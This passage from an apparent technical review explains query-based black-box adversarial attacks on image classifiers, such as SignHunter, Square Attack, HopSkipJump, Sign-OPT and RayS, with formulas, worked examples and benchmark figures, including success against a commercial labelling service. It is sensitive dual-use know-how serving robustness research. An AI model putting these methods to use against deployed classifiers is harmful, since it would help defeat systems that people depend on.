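Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly beforehand, which for ImageNet was 792 of 1,000. Correct signs for the largest 30 per cent of gradient entries were enough to make the networks misclassify about 70 per cent of these images in each dataset.

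Reaching the accuracy that these experiments found sufficient still takes many queries. By the √(Q/d) rule, a cosine similarity of 0.2 on a network with 268,203 inputs requires about 10,700 random directions. An attacker can use those queries for one fairly good estimate or for hundreds of poor ones.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry also asked whether a better formula could estimate the gradient more accurately from the same queries. They compared NES with least squares, which picks the smallest gradient consistent with all the measured slopes. They proved that the two give nearly the same result when the number of queries is much smaller than d, and that least squares is optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. To do better, the attacker needs some prior knowledge of the gradient.

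### Using earlier gradients and neighbouring pixels

Gradients in image attacks are fairly predictable. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at consecutive steps of an NES attack. They also found that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient entries, so averaging the entries within each square tile of the image changes the gradient's direction relatively little. NES uses neither pattern and computes each estimate from scratch.

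Their attack is known as the bandit attack, after a class of problems in which a player learns only the payoff of the action they chose. The attacker keeps a running guess v of the gradient and improves it with two queries per iteration. They draw a random vector u and update the guess by

v ← v + c (f(x + μ(v + βu)) − f(x + μ(v − βu))) u,

where β and c are small constants. If leaning towards u gives a higher value of f than leaning away from it, the attacker adds some of u to the guess, and otherwise subtracts some. They then move the image one step along v. Because v carries over to the next iteration, two queries can be enough where NES uses 50. To take advantage of the tiles, the attacker stores v at a lower resolution and enlarges it for each query. On ImageNet, this makes the search space about 36 times smaller.

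Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the attacks on an ImageNet network under an l∞ limit, with at most 10,000 queries per image. NES failed on 22.2 per cent of images and took 1,735 queries on average when it succeeded. Reusing earlier gradients cut the failure rate to 11.6 per cent. The average rose slightly to 1,781 queries because it now included harder images on which NES had failed, but it fell to 1,214 on the images on which NES also succeeded. Also using tiles cut the failure rate to 4.6 per cent and the average on those same images to 703.

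### Estimating only the signs

Under an l∞ limit, the attacker uses only the signs of the gradient, so measuring the size of each entry is partly wasted effort. ZO-SignSGD estimates the gradient from random directions as usual, then keeps only the signs. In tests by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, ZO-SignSGD converged faster than NES. Their own later attack, SignHunter, searches for the signs directly.

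Like RayS, SignHunter flips signs in ever smaller blocks, from the whole image down to single numbers. It starts with random signs and keeps a flip if f is at least as high as the best value so far. This works because, for a small perturbation, each number contributes separately to f. Flipping a block of signs raises f if the wrong signs in the block outweigh the right ones.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 1, −2, −1) and the attacker starts with four plus signs, so the contributions add up to 3 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 1. Flipping all four signs lowers the total to −1, so the attacker undoes the flip. Flipping the first half gives −7, so the attacker undoes that too. Flipping the second half gives 7, and all four signs are now right. The search is short here because the wrong signs are next to each other. If they alternated with the right ones, the attacker would have to flip signs one at a time.

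Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete search matches the one-step attack with the true gradient, as long as the contributions are separate. The guarantee has little practical value for large images, because a complete search takes at least 2d queries, or more than half a million on their ImageNet network. Even if an ideal oracle told the attacker how many signs were wrong, recovering every sign would take at least d / log₂(d + 1) queries, or about 14,900. In practice, SignHunter usually succeeds long before it has found all the signs. Across three datasets and two norms, with a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed 3.8 times less often than NES, ZO-SignSGD and the bandit attack combined, and used 2.5 times fewer queries.

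SignHunter has a smaller advantage under an l2 limit because it always changes every input value by the same amount. On MNIST, it could change each pixel by about 0.1 under the l2 limit of 3, compared with 0.3 under the l∞ limit. On ImageNet with the l2 norm, the bandit attack was more efficient than SignHunter at success rates above about 35 per cent.

SignHunter also did almost as well as a gradient-based attack against a CIFAR-10 network hardened by training on adversarial examples. With at most 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter reduced the network's accuracy to 47.16 per cent. The gradient-based attack, which had full access to the network, reduced it to 45.71 per cent in 200 steps.

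### Guidance from a surrogate model

An attacker who has a surrogate model can build its gradient into the random directions. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, summarise one way to do so. Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and w a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The attacker probes along

u = √λ v + √(1 − λ) w,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the attacker trusts the surrogate. With λ = 0 the attacker ignores v, and with λ = 1 they probe only along v.

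Suya and colleagues doubted that this would help. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the gradients of the surrogate and the target were almost at right angles, as earlier work had found on ImageNet. They had more success using the surrogate to choose a starting point. They ran a gradient-based attack on the surrogate, and if the result failed to fool the target, they started a query-based attack from that result. This reduced the average number of queries by more than 75 per cent for normally trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

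But in the later benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the best score-based attacks were MCG and PRGF, which both use surrogate models when estimating the target's gradient. The two findings may be compatible, because a surrogate gradient almost at right angles to the target's can still be useful in a space with so many dimensions. By the √(Q/d) rule, a surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 would be as good as an estimate from about 670 random directions on a network with 268,203 inputs.

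### Random search

A random-search attacker proposes a change to the image, compares the scores before and after, and keeps the change only if it helps. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, one of the simplest examples. The attacker prepares a set of directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, such as one direction per input number. They pick an unused direction at random and add 0.2 times that direction to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, they keep the change. Otherwise they try subtracting the same amount, and if that doesn't help either, they move on to another direction. Each direction tried takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

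Because the directions are at right angles to each other, T accepted changes of length 0.2 produce a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.2 × √T, which is 4 after 400 changes. How often a change helps depends on the choice of directions. Either adding or subtracting the direction helped for 73 per cent of single pixels and 98 per cent of smooth, low-frequency wave patterns spread across the image. The wave patterns reduced the median number of queries for untargeted ImageNet attacks from 944 to 582, but the attack failed on a few more images.

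Andriushchenko and colleagues criticise SimBA for making only small changes and being unable to undo bad ones, since it never uses a direction twice. Their Square Attack uses nearly the whole perturbation budget from the start. In the l∞ version, the attacker first adds vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that shift each colour value up or down by ε. Each iteration, the attacker picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε at random, and makes one query. The new square is kept if the margin loss falls.

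The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations, and four more times after that. A square that starts at 5 per cent of a 224 × 224 image shrinks from 50 pixels wide to 3 after all eight halvings. On ImageNet, untargeted Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter, the best previous l∞ attack.

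*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) notes that the margin loss implicitly steers Square Attack towards the nearest decision boundary, because it rewards raising the score of the strongest wrong class. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it lacks this guidance and the attack drifts.

### Is random search a gradient estimate?

A small enough random-search step is close to a gradient estimate from a single direction. A small change δ raises f if ∇f(x) · δ is positive, so comparing the scores before and after the change gives the sign of the directional derivative along δ. If f were exactly linear, SimBA with one direction per input number would recover the signs of the gradient one at a time. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence result for random search similar to those for gradient-estimation methods. It requires the proposals to overlap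 sufficiently, on average, with any direction the gradient might have. The proposals of the l∞ Square Attack don't directly meet this condition, so the proof covers only a variant of the attack.

Random search stops resembling gradient estimation when the changes are large. A gradient estimator uses a short probe to predict what a longer step will do, then takes the step whether or not the prediction was right. In random search, the attacker has already seen the score of the image they move to, so neither curvature nor a masked gradient can mislead them. *DP-TRAE* (2025) makes a similar distinction for SimBA, which it compares to finite differences but does not count as gradient estimation. The disadvantage of random search is that rejected proposals make no progress. A Square Attack user who rejects 25 squares still has the same image, whereas NES combines 25 weak measurements into one step.

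SignHunter is on the borderline between gradient estimation and search. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe it as gradient estimation, but it operates as a search that proposes blocks of sign flips and keeps those that help. They set the probe length to the full perturbation budget, so every query tests a possible adversarial example.

### Published results and current use

The table gives average query counts for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with the l2 norm. The ZOO entry is the maximum number of queries because the ZOO paper does not report an average.

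| Attack | Measured by | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Chen, Zhang and colleagues | up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES | Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry | 2,938 | 65.6% |
| Bandit, earlier gradients only | Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry | 2,690 | 69.6% |
| Bandit, with tiles | Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry | 1,858 | 84.5% |
| NES | Guo and colleagues | 28,174 | 85.4% |
| Bandit, with tiles | Guo and colleagues | 5,251 | 80.5% |
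| SimBA, single pixels | Guo and colleagues | 1,665 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, wave patterns | Guo and colleagues | 1,283 | 97.8% |

The two averages for NES differ by a factor of almost ten. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tuned its settings and stopped at 10,000 queries, so their average excludes successes that would have needed more. Guo and colleagues used the default settings and attacked a different network. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers, although researchers have more reason to tune their own attack than the attacks they compare it with.

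Zheng and colleagues avoid some of these problems by running attacks published from 2017 to 2023 in a single framework. Square Attack was the best random-search method, and SignHunter was the best gradient estimator that doesn't use a surrogate. Both ranked behind the surrogate-guided MCG.

The older attacks are still used. *Opportunistic Target Selection* reviews SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack as the main score-based methods. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls SimBA a strong baseline, and *DP-TRAE* adapts SimBA's procedure to change groups of neighbouring pixels at once, because changing single pixels takes too many queries.

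Square Attack is also used to test defences. Croce and Hein made it one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, their 2020 test suite, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses to compare hardened models. The other three attacks use the model's gradient, so Square Attack can expose a defence that only masks the gradient.

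## How is a direction estimated from labels alone?

Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, so a decision-based attacker first finds a point on the boundary, then queries nearby points and uses each label to tell which side the point is on. HopSkipJump uses these labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. OPT and Sign-OPT instead estimate how the distance to the boundary, g(θ), changes as the search direction θ changes.

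### Averaging labels around a boundary point

Let x_b be a boundary point, u₁ to u_Q random vectors of length 1, and μ the probe length. Chen and colleagues estimate the direction of the gradient of S at x_b by

ĝ = (1/Q) × the sum over j of φ(x_b + μuⱼ) uⱼ.

Since φ is 1 at a misclassified point and −1 elsewhere, the attacker adds the vectors that lead into the misclassified region and subtracts the others. Testing each vector takes one query.

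Suppose an image has only two numbers, the boundary is a horizontal line, and the model misclassifies every point above it. The attacker draws the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6), (−0.28, −0.96) and (0.96, −0.28). The first two lead upwards, so the attacker adds them. The last two lead downwards, so the attacker subtracts them, which is the same as adding (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.96, 0.28). The sum is (−0.88, 2.64), only 18 degrees from straight up, because the four vectors in the sum all have positive vertical parts, while their horizontal parts partly cancel. With more vectors the horizontal parts cancel more completely, and the same happens in any number of dimensions.

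On a flat boundary, φ(x_b + μu) is the sign of the dot product ∇S · u. The formula is therefore the random-direction estimate from score-based attacks, but with the sign of each slope instead of its measured value. It doesn't give the size of the gradient, which the attacker doesn't need because a separate search sets the step length.

### Curvature and boundary error

If the boundary curves, a probe can land on a different side from the one the gradient at x_b predicts. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting bias. The cosine of the angle between the true gradient and the estimate's average over infinitely many probes is at least

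1 − 9L²μ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where L limits how fast the gradient of S changes from one point to another. When S is linear, L is 0 and there is no bias. Halving the probe length cuts the possible shortfall to a quarter. To keep the bound equally tight for larger images, the attacker has to shrink μ in proportion to 1/d.

But a probe can also be too short, because a binary search stops near the boundary, not exactly on it. In many dimensions, a random vector is almost parallel to the boundary, so a probe of length μ typically moves only μ/√d toward or away from it. If x_b lies deeper than that inside the misclassified region, nearly every probe returns the same answer, and the estimate is little more than an average of random vectors.

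Chen and colleagues balance the two errors by making the probe √d times as long as the largest error the binary search allows. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers with random outputs, states the same relation. Under the l2 norm, the probe length is the distance from the source image divided by d. For a 224 × 224 colour image at a distance of 10, that is about 0.00007. Each number in the image changes by roughly 0.0000002, which is far too small a change to remain after the rounding in an ordinary image file.

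Even with these settings, the point may be so far from the boundary that the labels are lopsided. Suppose the model misclassifies 84 of 100 probes. The average label is then 0.68, and Chen and colleagues subtract this average from every label before weighting the vectors. The 84 common labels become weights of 0.32 and the 16 rare ones become weights of −1.68, so the weights sum to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this correction reduces the random error of the estimate when the labels are lopsided enough relative to the number of probes.

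### Minimising the boundary distance

The boundary distance g(θ) usually changes gradually as θ turns, even though the label jumps from one class to another. Cheng, Le and colleagues could therefore apply finite differences to it. For a random vector u with normally distributed entries, OPT's estimate is

ĝ = ((g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β) u,

with β = 0.005. The attacker averages this over 20 random vectors and moves θ a step against the result, because the aim is to make g smaller.

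This also works on classifiers that have no gradient. Cheng, Le and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify an input through a long series of yes-or-no rules, so their output changes only in jumps. The attack found adversarial examples with imperceptible perturbations within 30,000 queries.

Each value of g takes a distance measurement of several queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues avoid most of these in Sign-OPT by keeping only the sign of each change:

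ĝ = (1/Q) × the sum over j of sign(g(θ + βuⱼ) − g(θ)) uⱼ.

Finding each sign takes one query, at the old distance g(θ) along the altered direction. The sign is −1 if the model misclassifies that point and +1 otherwise.

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump estimate almost the same vector. Lengthening θ doesn't change its direction, so the gradient of g has no component along θ. Apart from that missing component, the gradient of g lies along the same line as the gradient of S at the boundary point. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Cheng, Singh and colleagues found that the two attacks needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation. They attribute this to HopSkipJump's "one-point" estimate, which they say has more random error than their own two-point one. But the two estimates differ little, since both attacks locate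 the boundary once and then use one label per random vector.

Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried to get a better gradient estimate from the same answers. Each sign limits where the gradient can point, and a variant called SVM-OPT computes the shortest vector that satisfies all the limits. It performed almost identically to the plain average. Least squares had given just as little improvement in score-based attacks.

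The number of random vectors mattered more for speed than for the final result. With few vectors, the estimates were noisy and progress was slow, while with many, each estimate took many queries. A good compromise was 200. The accompanying convergence proof is less reassuring, because its bound on the remaining gradient includes a term proportional to d/√Q, which doesn't shrink with more iterations.

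Using signs greatly reduced the size of the perturbation. On an ImageNet network, Sign-OPT reached an l2 distance of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack.

### How accurate is an estimate from 200 signs?

The accuracy of such an estimate has a simple formula. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, derived it for a version of Sign-OPT whose random directions are all at right angles to one another, and Xu and colleagues build their own attack on it. With Q directions and d input numbers, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

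(1/d) × (2(Q − 1)/π + 1).

To derive the formula, let aⱼ be the cosine between the gradient and uⱼ. The estimate is a sum of Q perpendicular unit vectors, so its length is √Q. The attacker flips every vector that points away from the gradient, so each vector contributes |aⱼ|, and the estimate's cosine with the gradient is (|a₁| + … + |a_Q|)/√Q. Squaring the sum gives Q squares, which average 1/d each, and Q(Q − 1) products of different terms, which average 2/(πd) each. Dividing the total by Q gives the formula.

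For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528. With Q = 200, the bracket is 2 × 199/π + 1, or about 127.7, and the expected squared cosine is 0.00085. The cosine is about 0.03, so the estimate is about 88 degrees from the true gradient. This cosine is about 11 times that of a single random direction.

Exact slopes along the same 200 directions would give an expected squared cosine of Q/d, or 0.0013, and a cosine of about 0.036. Keeping only the signs therefore multiplies the squared cosine by about 2/π, or 0.64, but takes roughly a tenth of the queries. If a distance measurement takes 10 queries, 2,000 queries give either 200 exact slopes, with a cosine of 0.036, or 2,000 signs, with a cosine of 0.092, which is about 2.5 times as large. This comparison is calculated from the two formulas and is not an experimental result.

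The calculation assumes a flat boundary that is located without error. Signs also lose their advantage when there are as many directions as input dimensions, because exact slopes would then recover the gradient completely, while the estimate from signs would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with it. No attacker on large images uses anywhere near that many queries.

### Sampling in fewer dimensions

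The formula also implies that searching in fewer dimensions can improve the estimate. Suppose the attacker draws all random vectors from a subspace, such as coarse 56 × 56 colour patterns enlarged to the full image. This subspace has 9,408 dimensions, 16 times fewer than the image. The attacker can then estimate only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace, but estimates that part more accurately. The two effects cancel if the subspace contains one sixteenth of the gradient's squared length, which is the average for a randomly chosen subspace of this size. If it contains half, the cosine between the true gradient and an estimate from 200 signs rises from 0.03 to about 0.08.

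QEBA, a 2020 refinement of HopSkipJump, uses this idea with three kinds of subspace: those based on spatial transformations such as resizing, on low-frequency patterns, and on intrinsic features of images. In the QEBA paper's tests on Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, the average l2 distance after 2,000 queries was 16.5 with QEBA and 44.5 with HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, the distances were 3.7 and 11.7.

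Coarse patterns rely on neighbouring pixels having similar gradient entries, which is less common at the edges of objects. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, compared neighbouring pixels in 50 ImageNet images. The more two neighbours differed in colour value, the less often their gradient entries had the same sign. Their attack therefore smooths each random vector with a filter that averages over similar neighbouring pixels but not across edges.

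The same paper examines whether a decision-based attacker can reuse earlier gradients, as the score-based bandit attack does. Consecutive gradients in a HopSkipJump run were not very similar for the first 50 steps, probably because a decision-based attack starts far from the source image and makes long moves at first. They became more similar later. The paper's attack therefore adds earlier estimates to the current one only if they come from images close to the current image. This limits the benefit for an attacker with few queries, because HopSkipJump takes only about 50 steps in 25,000 queries.

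### Adding a surrogate's gradient

A surrogate model offers a direction that may be much better than a random one. Ma and colleagues want the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance with respect to the direction θ, but they can't backpropagate through the binary search that finds this distance. They therefore run the search on the surrogate first, which takes no queries to the target, then hold the distance fixed and compute the gradient of the surrogate's margin with respect to θ. They prove that this gradient is proportional to the one they want.

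The simplest way to use this vector is to substitute it for one of the 200 random vectors and give it a weight of +1 or −1 like the rest. Ma and colleagues call this version Prior-Sign-OPT. It makes poor use of a good surrogate, because even if the surrogate's gradient matched the target's exactly, the 199 random vectors would dilute it, and the estimate's cosine with the target's gradient would be only 1/√200, or about 0.07.

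In Prior-OPT, the attacker first combines the random vectors into a single vector v, using one label for each. Two proper distance measurements then give the slope of g along v and along the surrogate's vector p, and the estimate is

ĝ = (slope along p) × p + (slope along v) × v.

A surrogate that closely matches the target gets a large weight, and a useless one gets a weight near zero. This adds few queries, because the attacker measures distances along only two directions.

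If the surrogate's vector has a cosine of a with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine of the whole estimate is

a² + (1 − a²) × (2(Q − 2)/π + 1) / (d − 1).

With a = 0.1 and the image size used above, this gives a cosine of about 0.10, more than three times that of the random vectors alone. By Ma and colleagues' approximate condition, the surrogate improves the estimate whenever a² is greater than 2/(πd), which for this image size means a cosine above about 0.002.

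In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the average l2 distance after 5,000 queries was 18.3 with Sign-OPT, 5.7 with one surrogate and 3.9 with two. But a surrogate whose design differed from the target model's could make the final result worse. Against a vision transformer, which is built differently from the convolutional networks in most earlier tests, Prior-OPT with a convolutional surrogate reached 5.2 after 10,000 queries, while Sign-OPT reached 4.6 without a surrogate. Adding a second surrogate with some transformer components reduced Prior-OPT's distance to 3.6.

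Targeted attacks show a similar reversal. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate was ahead of Sign-OPT after 5,000 queries (33.5 against 42.9) but behind after 20,000 (19.8 against 16.3). This is consistent with the formula, which only gives the accuracy of one estimate under ideal measurements. An attacker who follows more accurate estimates can still end up at a worse local minimum.

Ma and colleagues also used the surrogate to choose the initial direction, by first building an adversarial example on it. With one surrogate, against Inception-v4, this reduced the distance after 1,000 queries from 49.3 to 22.9. After 10,000 queries, the distance was 4.5 with this initial direction and 4.0 without it.

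### Momentum and a look-ahead point

Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT use each gradient estimate for one step and then discard it. ARS-OPT, an attack by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum, a standard way to speed up optimisation by letting earlier steps influence later ones. It keeps the search direction θ and a second vector m, which starts equal to θ and accumulates past estimates. Each iteration has three steps.

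1. Look ahead. The attacker computes a point between the two vectors, (1 − w)θ + wm, where w is between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the gradient of g at this look-ahead point instead of at θ.
3. Update both vectors. The new θ is the look-ahead point minus a step along the estimate, and m moves by a separate step of its own.

The attacker combines Q signs into a vector v, as in Sign-OPT, and measures the slope of g along v. The product of the slope and v sets the step for θ. On average, this product equals the true gradient multiplied by the expected squared cosine, which is small. For m, Xu and colleagues therefore divide the product by this factor, which means multiplying it by about 1,180 in the example with 200 signs. A single estimate is then extremely noisy, but the estimates average to the true gradient, as the convergence proof requires. The proof also sets a small step size for m, which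 limits the effect of the noise.

Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the current boundary distance and the smallest possible one shrinks as 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Doubling the iterations would cut the bound to a quarter, compared with roughly half for Sign-OPT. The proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that the boundary distance is a smooth, convex function of θ.

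Convexity is a strong assumption here, because it fails even when the boundary is flat. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. If a flat boundary lies at height 1 above the source image, the boundary distance is 1 along the direction (0, 1) and 1.20 along (2, 3), an average of 1.10. Along (1, 2), which is halfway between them, the distance is 1.12, which is more than the average.

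The constants in the bound also matter, because the proof multiplies T by the expected squared cosine, which is 0.00085 for 200 signs on a 224 × 224 image. The faster rate would therefore take thousands of iterations to show, but 20,000 queries allow fewer than 100 iterations with 200 signs each. The theorem gives a reason to try momentum, but the evidence that it helps comes from the experiments.

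The table shows average l2 distances that Xu and colleagues measured on 1,000 ImageNet images. Swin is a transformer network. ARS-OPT-S is ARS-OPT with random vectors drawn from the 9,408-dimensional subspace, and PARS-OPT is ARS-OPT with surrogate gradients. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT each use two surrogates.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
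|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| Prior-OPT | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

Momentum helped most in targeted attacks, where Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT tend to stall. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. Restricting the search to the subspace improved ARS-OPT in all four columns, but it didn't combine well with the surrogates in short attacks. After 2,000 untargeted queries on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT with two surrogates reached 9.9 without the subspace and 20.5 with it.

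Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. An attack counted as successful if its perturbation was no larger than changing every number in the image by about 0.03. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4 per cent of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7 per cent, Prior-OPT with two surrogates on 73.4 per cent, and PARS-OPT with the same two surrogates on 78.8 per cent. Surrogate gradients raised the success rate on CLIP far more than momentum did.

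These distances are not comparable with those in older papers. Chen and colleagues reported a median of 2.30 for HopSkipJump after 5,000 untargeted queries on an ImageNet network, while Ma and colleagues reported an average of 20.6 for the same attack and budget on Inception-v4. The network, the image size and the choice of median or average all differ.

### Flipping signs in blocks

RayS, the l∞ attack by Chen and Gu, flips signs in ever smaller blocks instead of averaging random vectors. On a flat boundary, this search still leads towards the signs of the gradient. If S is linear, the boundary distance along a sign vector s, measured in the l∞ norm, is

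−S(x₀) / (∇S · s),

provided the dot product is positive. The distance is smallest when the dot product is largest, and that happens when every sign in s matches the gradient.

If the gradient is (3, 1, −2, −1), as in the SignHunter example, and S(x₀) = −0.7, then four plus signs give a dot product of 1, so the boundary is at a distance of 0.7. Flipping all the signs makes the dot product negative, and the attacker never reaches the boundary. Flipping only the second half raises the dot product to 7 and reduces the distance to 0.1. RayS thus finds the same signs as SignHunter, but from labels alone.

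In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this connection into a general analysis. They argue that sign-flipping attacks approximate the sign of the true gradient and can eventually match the one-step attack that uses it. Their first theorem gives a number of random sign vectors that is enough to find one with a chosen cosine to the gradient, and this number grows exponentially with d. If the formula's unknown constant is 1, it gives about 15 trillion vectors for an even chance of a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem is little help in explaining RayS, because it describes independent random guesses, while RayS keeps every improvement and builds on it.

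The second theorem covers the block search itself. It states that the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones is at least

(‖∇‖₁ / G) × (1 − e),

where ‖∇‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, G is an upper limit on the size of any one entry, and e is the accumulated error from choosing blocks that were not the best available. If all entries are equally large and e is 0, every sign is correct. If the average entry is a tenth of the largest, the theorem guarantees only that 55 per cent of the signs are correct. The theorem also puts no limit on e, so the guarantee is useful only if the attacker chooses good blocks.

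Across 1,000 ImageNet images, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine between RayS's direction and the true gradient's signs rose slowly as the attack made more queries. They attribute the slow progress to blocks that contain conflicting signs, because flipping a whole block corrects some signs and makes others wrong. Among the largest 2 per cent of gradient entries, the sign changed at almost every entry in convolutional networks and about every two entries in vision transformers. The earlier finding that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients may therefore be true on average but not for the entries that matter most.

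DPAttack changes both the starting direction and the blocks. It adds random noise to the source image's frequency components, with more noise in the components that vary more across the image, and starts with the signs of the resulting pixel changes instead of +1 everywhere. This takes no queries. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the average l∞ distance to the boundary along the starting direction was 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS and 0.363 for Gaussian noise.

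The new starting direction consists of runs of equal signs. DPAttack flips whole runs or groups of runs instead of cutting the image into equal blocks. On ImageNet, this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search, depending on a setting, instead of 150,000 separate numbers.

DPAttack's advantage is greatest when queries are scarce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked 200 images on ResNet-50 with an l∞ limit of 0.05. With at most 50 queries per image, DPAttack succeeded on 55 per cent, RayS on 16.5 per cent and ADBA, a later refinement of RayS, on 22.5 per cent. With 1,000 queries, the rates rose to 97.5, 89.5 and 93.5 per cent. On an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples, the three attacks were closer, at 48.5, 44.5 and 45 per cent after 1,000 queries. Against Google's commercial image-labelling service, DPAttack succeeded on every test image with an average of 19 queries, while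 ADBA succeeded on 53 per cent.

A further experiment separated the effect of the starting direction from that of the blocks. On a vision transformer with at most 500 queries, ADBA's equal blocks had a success rate of 75.5 per cent whether the starting direction was noise-based or +1 everywhere. With the noise-based start and blocks that followed its runs, the rate rose to 85.5 per cent.

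## How does line search find the boundary and set the step?

Attackers use line search to locate the decision boundary between a misclassified image and the source image, and to choose how far to move along an estimated direction. Each search has to find only one number, so it usually takes far fewer queries than estimating the direction.

### Binary search

Suppose the line from the source image to a misclassified image has length 1 and the boundary lies at 0.3. The attacker queries the midpoint, 0.5, which the model misclassifies, so the boundary must be between 0 and 0.5. The next midpoint, 0.25, gets the correct label, which leaves 0.25 to 0.5. The model misclassifies the next two midpoints, 0.375 and 0.3125, so after four queries the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.3125. The attacker stops when the interval is no longer than the tolerance η and keeps the misclassified endpoint.

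Binary search takes log₂(starting length / η) queries, rounded up, where η is the tolerance. For a starting length of 1, a tolerance of 0.001 takes 10 queries and a tolerance of 1/255 takes 8. For a starting length of 10, a tolerance of 0.001 takes 14. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, note that no other method does better in the worst case.

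They also describe a version for attackers who want to know the distance to the boundary to within a given percentage. The attacker queries the geometric mean of the two ends instead of the midpoint. If the boundary lies between 1 and 16 and the attacker wants the distance to within 10 per cent, the first query is at √(1 × 16) = 4, and five queries are enough. An ordinary binary search would need eight queries to guarantee the same accuracy, because the boundary might be at 1, where 10 per cent means a tolerance of 0.1.

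### When the label changes more than once

Binary search assumes that the label changes only once along the line. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to the egg-dropping puzzle, in which an egg survives a fall from every floor up to some unknown one and breaks from every floor above it. With a classifier, however, the label can change more than once along the line.

Suppose the model misclassifies points between 0.3 and 0.4 and again from 0.7 onwards. The boundary distance is 0.3, where the first misclassified point lies. But the query at 0.5 returns the correct label, so the attacker discards the nearer half of the line and ends up at 0.7. If the first misclassified stretch ran from 0.3 to 0.6, the query at 0.5 would fall inside it and the search would find 0.3.

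The result is still a usable adversarial example because the search always keeps one misclassified endpoint, but it may be farther from the source image than necessary. If the model's outputs are noisy, a single incorrect output can also send the search into the wrong half of the interval.

An attacker could avoid the problem by moving outwards from the source image in steps of 0.001, but that takes 300 queries here. Debenedetti and colleagues move inwards from the misclassified end when some answers are worse for the attacker than others, but in this example that search would stop at 0.7.

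The assumption holds if either region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the correctly classified region is convex and a point on the line belongs to it, then so does everything between that point and the source image. A neural network's regions aren't guaranteed to be convex. Maho and colleagues cite experiments in which the boundaries of deep networks were fairly smooth and only slightly curved, which supports the assumption for short searches near a known boundary point. This evidence is weaker support for the first search of an attack, which may start from random noise or a photograph of something else.

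### Choosing the step

After estimating a direction u, an attacker must decide how far to follow it. In OPT and Sign-OPT, the attacker starts with a small step size α and doubles it as long as the boundary distance along θ + αu keeps falling.

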